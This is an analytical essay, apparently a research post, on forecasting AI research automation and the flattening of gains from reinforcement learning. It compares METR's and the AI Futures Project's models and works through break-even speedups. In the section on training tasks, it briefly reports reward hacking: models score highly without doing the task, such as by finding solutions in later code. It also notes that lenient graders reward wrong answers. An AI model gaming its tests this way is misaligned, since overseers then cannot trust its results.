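More compute helps little without suitable tasks to train on. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at frontier AI companies, smaller laboratories and start-ups that build training environments. Several said that one task costs between $200 and $2,000. A simulated copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000.

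These prices are high, but companies can afford them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of compute for each task, so even a $2,000 task costs less than the compute spent on it. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

Interviewees were more worried about quality. One founder of an environment company called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck". Experts are not especially hard to find, but someone has to manage them and check their work. Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. Making a grader robust to this takes many rounds of testing.

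Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time initially, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A company with a fixed set of tasks will therefore see its gains level off even if the training method still works. A forecaster who saw only the scores could not distinguish this from diminishing returns to compute. Adding harder tasks and seeing whether progress resumes would help distinguish them.

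The shortage will differ between fields. Mathematics problems are cheap to produce because they rarely need a simulated environment, but one founder said training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Demand is growing for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. In coding, a program can check whether the software passes its tests, but it can't as easily judge whether an engineer would consider the design good.

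### How partial automation could delay the flattening

AI could ease all of these limits by writing tasks, grading answers and finding more efficient algorithms. The slowdown would then depend partly on how much research is already automated.

The evidence on how well AI can help build training tasks is mixed. AI tools have helped one employee generate about a thousand environments, but OpenAI's agents succeed at only 29% of the work of building them. A researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Another treated contractors' use of language models as a quality-control problem.

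The benefit of having AI write tasks depends mainly on how long it takes to check them. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to write a good task, and 29% of the tasks that AI writes are good. If the expert can check one in an hour, each good task takes about three and a half hours, and the supply nearly triples. If checking takes three hours, the advantage disappears.

Language models already grade some answers against a written list of criteria, which could extend reinforcement learning to fields where answers can't be checked quickly. But even a small rate of grading errors can seriously distort training on hard tasks. If a model answers correctly 2% of the time, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 71% of the rewarded answers will be wrong. The model would mostly learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. A better AI grader might therefore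 delay the slowdown in gains more than a larger number of tasks would.

Better algorithms can bring large gains without much extra compute. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the first reasoning model far outperformed its likely predecessor on mathematics and science tests because of a new training method rather than much more training compute. But people invented that method, and in November 2026 OpenAI's post-training researchers, whose field includes reinforcement learning, still credited people with every idea they named.

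Agents could more easily help compare existing methods, since they are already fairly good at monitoring training runs. Khatri and colleagues built their best method by testing and combining other researchers' techniques. But they used 16,000 GPU-hours for each of the final comparisons, and AI labour does not remove the need for that compute. Their curves help reduce it, because a company can abandon a method once the first half of a run predicts a low ceiling.

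Faster algorithmic progress could offset part of this slowdown. For a rough estimate, suppose reinforcement learning becomes five times as efficient every year, the rate that METR's forecasting model assumes for AI software in general. Once compute for reinforcement learning is growing only fourfold a year, the two together are equivalent to 20-fold growth in compute, or 1.3 tenfold increases a year, down from 3.1 before parity. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 25-fold a year and the combined figure would be 2.0. In this example, partial automation makes up for about two fifths of the slowdown.

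Nobody has measured this effect directly. METR's view that no major bottleneck was visible for the next twelve months is consistent with it, but that view concerns AI progress as a whole. A company could test the effect more directly by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one on tasks written by people and the other on tasks written by AI, and comparing the ceilings of the two curves. It could repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether AI was getting better at postponing the flattening.

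## Building the forecast and testing it against the two-date race

If automation can postpone the flattening of gains from reinforcement learning, and weaker gains can delay automation, a forecast has to track both over time. Several groups have built models of automation in which the share of research that AI can do rises gradually and feeds back into the pace of progress. These models calculate dates instead of taking them as inputs from the forecaster.

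### Davidson's framework

The approach goes back to Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, which the AI Futures Project outlines in the announcement of its own model. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

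The model works as a loop. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. That share, together with the computing power for experiments and for running AI workers, determines how much research gets done. The research makes software more efficient, though each improvement takes more work than the last. Better software and larger training runs then raise effective compute.

Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to automate 100% of tasks as to automate 20%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing that gap would take four years if AI's help made no difference to the pace. With its help, the later part of the gap takes less time than the earlier part. The forecaster has to guess the size of the gap rather than a date for automation, and that size depends on tasks nobody has yet automated.

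With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. Updating the inputs, without changing how the model treats automation, moves the forecast about a decade earlier, to a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related Epoch AI model that includes effects on the wider economy, gives 2034.

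### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the 20%-to-100% gap with a trend in benchmark results. In the original version of its model, from December 2025, the first stage covers the automation of coding. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon and estimates the horizon an automated coder would need, which gives the effective compute required for the milestone. In the model, the trend slows if chips or staff grow more slowly, and speeds up with help from AI. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

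In the second stage, AI improves from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher. How long this takes depends on how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI does the research without people, and the feedback loop either strengthens or weakens.

The project describes the third stage with a test that holds computing power and coding ability fixed after full automation, lets only research taste improve, and checks whether each doubling of the research speedup takes more or less time than the one before. With the model's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so if the first took a month, ten would take about 26 months. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so ten would take just over three months.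 Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and 17% are at least as extreme as *AI 2027*.

The project's simulations range from superintelligence within months of the superhuman AI researcher to a loop that stalls until companies get more compute. These outcomes are so far apart that a date for full automation gives little idea of what would follow.

The model also produces very wide ranges for the date. With Eli Lifland's settings, it gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance of the milestone arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085.

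### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa wrote a version with eight, which he says took about 15 hours, and METR published it in February 2026 as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of three equations:

*S*′ = *R* × *S*^(1−*β*)

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

In the first equation, *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *S*′ is how fast it rises, and *R* is the amount of research. The exponent *β* sets how much harder improvements become as *S* rises. If *β* is 0.65, software that is five times as efficient needs 2.8 times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

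The second equation gives the amount of research produced from human labour *L*, compute *C* and the automated share of tasks *f*. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI can do 75% of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human labour. This is Amdahl's law, assuming that AI does its own tasks fast enough that they never hold up the work. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much more research comes from adding labour and compute.

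The third equation produces the S-shaped rise in automation. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* is the automation velocity. METR draws the uncertain inputs at random from the ranges in the table.

| Input | METR's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
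| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

At the midpoint of each range, AI's share of the tasks rises from 37.5% to about 59% in the first year. Over that year, the growth of software efficiency slows from fivefold to about 4.3-fold a year, because discoveries get harder faster than research increases. With *β* at 0.3 instead of 0.65, growth accelerates to about ninefold a year. Progress can therefore speed up or slow down as automation rises, depending on *β*, which nobody has measured well.

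Growth in compute also increases research more than automation does in this model. With the same midpoints, going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the amount of research by about 2.3, while the assumed growth in compute nearly doubles the amount of research every year. This helps explain why METR found that labour's exact share of the total hardly affected the date.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output as at the start. High values of *β* and 1/*v* delay 99% automation most, but METR found that it happens after 2036 only when both are high.

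To be conservative, METR assumed that time horizons grow no faster than exponentially, that researchers cannot swap one task for another, and that AI never automates everything. A fourth assumption, that compute can make up for scarce labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model, brings the date forward. METR could not test the whole model on past data because there was hardly any automation to measure before 2025.

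Whether a forecast gives any date for full automation depends on whether its curve can reach 100%. METR's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding but with a ceiling of 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of ability. At that level, a curve with METR's ceiling would have reached 95%. METR calls the choice of 105% somewhat arbitrary, but a ceiling of 100% would mean that people always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which is also hard to believe. There is no data on the last few percent of tasks, where the two assumptions disagree.

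### Why the first revision moved the date back

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that its new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The project divided the larger difference, about five years, among four causes.

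| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counts as an input | About 1 year |

Part of the largest item was that the old model overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before they mastered coding. Half of this error came from the interpolation bug in the model's code and half from an optimistic choice of method.

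The other part was a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the amount of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In METR's equations, the growth rate doubles at first but then falls back, because the company reaches the harder discoveries sooner. With *β* at 0.65, software ends up about 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and then improves at its old rate. If software normally improves fivefold a year, that puts the company about eight months ahead.

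The new model's forecast included a smaller contribution from partial automation, which moved the date by years. Someone who forecasts the automated coder as a single date still has to make an assumption about that contribution, but may not notice.

### An objection to time horizons, and the 2026 revisions

METR's main objection to the AI Futures Model concerns one parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR found that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and argued that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work would give tighter results.

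Daniel Kokotajlo had found a smaller version of the same problem in December. Replacing his faster-than-exponential trend with an exponential one delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, the date moved up to 2030. He doubted that this pace would last, because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly once it made up most of their training compute. His view of the flattening therefore affected his date for automation, and a forecaster who estimated the two separately would have missed the connection.

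In the project's first update, in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, largely accepted METR's point. They acknowledged that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreements about the trend's shape lead to vastly different dates. They added two other ways to set the required ability. One is based on AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, is based on how much AI speeds up coding.

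A simple version of the second method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI made coding twice as fast, the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and an automated coder corresponded to a speedup of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the present speedup were only 1.2, the date would be about a year later. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, it would be about six months earlier.

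These differences are far smaller than the 21 years METR found, so the change answers much of the objection. It also brings the model closer to something people can observe, though coding speedups are hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the present speedup, and that value would move the date to early 2030.

In November the forecast changed far more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (a total acceleration of 1.9, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, gives 1.72). That put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

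The forecasters had to explain an outcome that was very unlikely under their own model. They listed possible causes but reached no firm conclusion. They used several simpler methods alongside the model to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
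| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

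The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on Anthropic's own records or on METR's study of the company, and some extend a trend that is only about a year old. Keeping only the few runs that match the new evidence is also questionable, because a model in which something that happened had less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and the remaining runs come from that same model. Selecting runs at exactly 1.7 also ignores the range of total accelerations that METR found plausible. If the total were 1.3, AI's share of it would give a speedup of only 1.24, which would not have been surprising.

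Other people who accept METR's findings draw different conclusions. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that a small change in the acceleration can greatly shift the date.

In less than two years, the group's model moved the date three to five years later, and its forecasts then moved earlier by about as much. The first revision came mainly from correcting the estimated effect of partial automation, which the two-date race leaves out, and the latest came mainly from new evidence about that effect.

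### A four-year example

These models cover the other half of the race in less detail. METR's equations have no term for reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo used his own judgment to account for its limits, and Lifland noted that the AI Futures Model assumed progress in data would keep pace with progress in algorithms. A small example can combine both halves.

Suppose AI normally improves by 1 unit a year, with 0.4 coming from reinforcement learning and 0.6 from everything else. A forecaster using the two-date race expects gains from reinforcement learning to stop after year 2 and automation to arrive after year 4. The forecaster therefore predicts progress of 1 unit a year for the first two years and 0.6 units a year for the next two.

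In a gradual case, reinforcement learning contributes 0.4 in the first year, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while AI makes other research 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 times as fast over the same four years. In year 3, for example, progress is 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4. In a slow case, reinforcement learning's contribution declines the same way, but AI speeds up other research to only 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times its normal pace.

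| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-date race | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Gradual case | 1.12 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.62 |
| Slow case | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 3.79 |

In all of these cases, nobody fully automates research within the four years, and gains from reinforcement learning are nearly or completely gone by the end. The flattening therefore comes before full automation every time. But in year 4, progress in the gradual case is three times as fast as the two-date race implies, and progress in the slow case is about 12% below normal, compared with the 40% that the race implies.

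Of the two simplifications in the two-date race, ignoring partial automation causes the larger error, at 2.22 units over the four years in the gradual case and 0.39 in the slow one. Treating the flattening as a sudden stop causes an error of 0.2 units in both cases. A forecaster with limited time should therefore estimate the speedup from partial automation before refining the date of the flattening, unless the speedup is very small.

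The example ignores how the two trends affect each other. If AI also helped to build training tasks, reinforcement learning would decline more slowly in the gradual case than in the slow one, and the two cases would be even further apart. If AI's usefulness for research came from reinforcement learning, the decline might instead hold back the later speedups of 2 and 3.

### The break-even speedup

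Whether progress slows down depends on whether other research speeds up enough to replace what reinforcement learning no longer provides. Let *r* be reinforcement learning's share of normal progress and *g* the speedup of everything else. Once gains from reinforcement learning have disappeared, progress is (1 − *r*) × *g*. Setting this equal to the normal pace of 1 gives:

break-even speedup = 1 / (1 − *r*)

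If reinforcement learning accounts for a 0.4 share of AI progress, other research has to go 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast to make up for losing all of its gains. If other research goes faster than that, AI improves more quickly than before.

While reinforcement learning still contributes, a smaller speedup is enough to break even. In the example, other research has to be 1.17 times as fast in year 2, 1.33 times in year 3 and 1.5 times in year 4. The gradual case exceeds the required speedup every year. The slow case falls short from year 2 onwards because, although AI speeds up research more each year, the required speedup rises faster.

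The result depends heavily on the share.

| Reinforcement learning's share of normal progress | Break-even speedup |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 60% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 5.00 |

A ten-percentage-point change matters little at the top of the table but a great deal at the bottom. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute can't stand in for its share of progress, because a method that uses half of a company's compute can provide much less or much more than half of the company's gains.

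One rough estimate comes from the 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's index in 2024. If reinforcement learning caused all of that acceleration, it provided 0.9 of every 1.9 points gained, or 47%, and the break-even speedup would be 1.9. This estimate is probably too high, since better data and longer chains of reasoning presumably contributed as well. The share also differs between skills, and may be well over half for mathematics. If reinforcement learning has so far done little for research taste, even a small speedup would more than make up for its flattening there.

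Some of the 0.6 from everything else comes from larger pretraining runs, which faster researchers do not affect. If that part is 0.2, research supplies the other 0.4 and must go twice as fast, producing 0.8, to keep progress at 1. Kwa guesses that overall research progress would double when AI makes researchers about 3.5 times as productive, so a company might need roughly that much help from AI to keep progress at 1.

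### Why a measured speedup does not fit the formula

Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 can't be compared directly with the break-even speedup of 1.67. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's progress, including the part that comes from reinforcement learning, while the formula uses the speedup of everything else. So although 1.7 is just above 1.67, it doesn't show that Anthropic could already lose all its gains from reinforcement learning without slowing down.

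The same total can arise in different ways. Suppose again that reinforcement learning normally provides 0.4 units and other research 0.6, and that AI has raised the total to 1.7.

| What AI has sped up | Reinforcement learning now provides | Other research now provides | Pace if reinforcement learning gains disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only other research | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Both equally | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
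| Mostly reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the last row, AI makes other research only 1.2 times as fast, and most of its help goes into building environments, grading answers and improving reinforcement learning itself. The company would look just as fast as in the other two rows until the gains ran out, and would then slow to well below its normal pace. This is plausible because the index METR used covers well-specified tasks, which reinforcement learning improves most.

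To tell these cases apart, a company would have to work out how much of its progress came from each source. It could measure how much its models gain from each stage of training and compare those gains with those of earlier models. It could also train a new base model with last year's reinforcement learning method and see how much of the improvement remained. METR may have seen such evidence at Anthropic, but the company's redactions prevent outsiders from filling in the table.

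The total also mixes two periods. Anthropic's old pace, the baseline, comes from months when companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and it would have been lower without that expansion. A forecaster who compares future progress with the 2024–2025 trend is therefore using a baseline that already includes unusually large gains from this scale-up, which are expected to flatten.

### The case for keeping two dates

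There is little reason so far to trust the gradual models, even though they make the two-date race look crude. METR says that models with more parameters can be more accurate but are also more prone to overfitting, or matching details of past data that do not carry over to the future. The AI Futures Model needed 33 guesses or estimates, and its developers were still surprised within three months. A forecaster who gives two dates, with ranges wide enough to reflect the uncertainty, makes fewer assumptions, and readers can quickly see where they disagree with the forecast.

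This is a good argument for simplicity but a weaker one for the two-date race, because Kokotajlo's three-number calculation is also simple and treats automation as gradual. The race also needs more than two numbers to forecast capabilities. In the four-year example, the forecaster could not use the date when reinforcement learning flattened without also knowing that it provided 40% of progress.

Another advantage of dates is that it is easier to check whether something happened by March 2028 than whether a curve had the right slope. thezvi makes the related point that, although AI self-improvement has no exact starting minute, it is still highly useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun and people are increasingly out of the loop. Governments and companies also have to make plans, which usually need deadlines.

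This works only if the milestones in the race are observable, and companies cannot easily tell when they have an automated coder, let alone when reinforcement learning has flattened. A forecast of a slope can also be shown wrong much sooner than a forecast of a date. The AI Futures Project gave a probability for a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026, and METR's report counted against it that same month. A forecaster who had named only a date in 2029 could have ignored the report. But METR's figure is itself an uncertain judgment, so a forecaster whose slope was wrong can dispute it.

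The best defence of the race is that it could be nearly right. If compute or a few human tasks limit the pace of everything else, automating most of the research changes little until AI removes the last bottleneck. Suppose AI gives no speedup in years 1 and 2, then speedups of 1.05 and 1.1, while the contribution from reinforcement learning stays at 0.4 for two years and then drops to 0.05 and 0. Progress would be 1, 1, 0.68 and 0.66, or 3.34 in total. The race's total of 3.2 is only 4% too low, and the forecaster can calculate it without modelling automation. If automation and the decline in reinforcement learning's contribution are both this abrupt, their order also matters, because a company that automated its research first would never go through the slump.

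*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to runaway progress, but argues that researchers can probably replace compute with labour more easily in AI research than estimates from the wider economy suggest. If so, speedups should appear well before full automation.

The sceptics' best recent evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares this data with popular forecasts and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

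This is a strong reason to distrust dates based on time horizons, but weaker evidence that the speedup is still close to 1. AI that completes only short tasks can save researchers a lot of time if they have many short tasks to hand over, and researchers may have given the agents harder work over those months. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his findings and METR's mostly concern different companies.

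The two-date race is accurate if the gains from automation come only at the end, and at Anthropic that condition has probably already failed. A speedup of 1.7 while people still lead most of the work doesn't fit it. With a speedup of 1.24, near the bottom of what METR considers plausible, the race would be more accurate, but it would still put progress without reinforcement learning at 0.6 when the figure could be 0.74.

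The two-date race could still describe the next few years accurately. If Anthropic's pace fell back towards its old rate in 2027 while AI kept taking over more of its research tasks, the present acceleration would have been a growth spurt, and any further large gain would have to wait until AI could do the remaining tasks.
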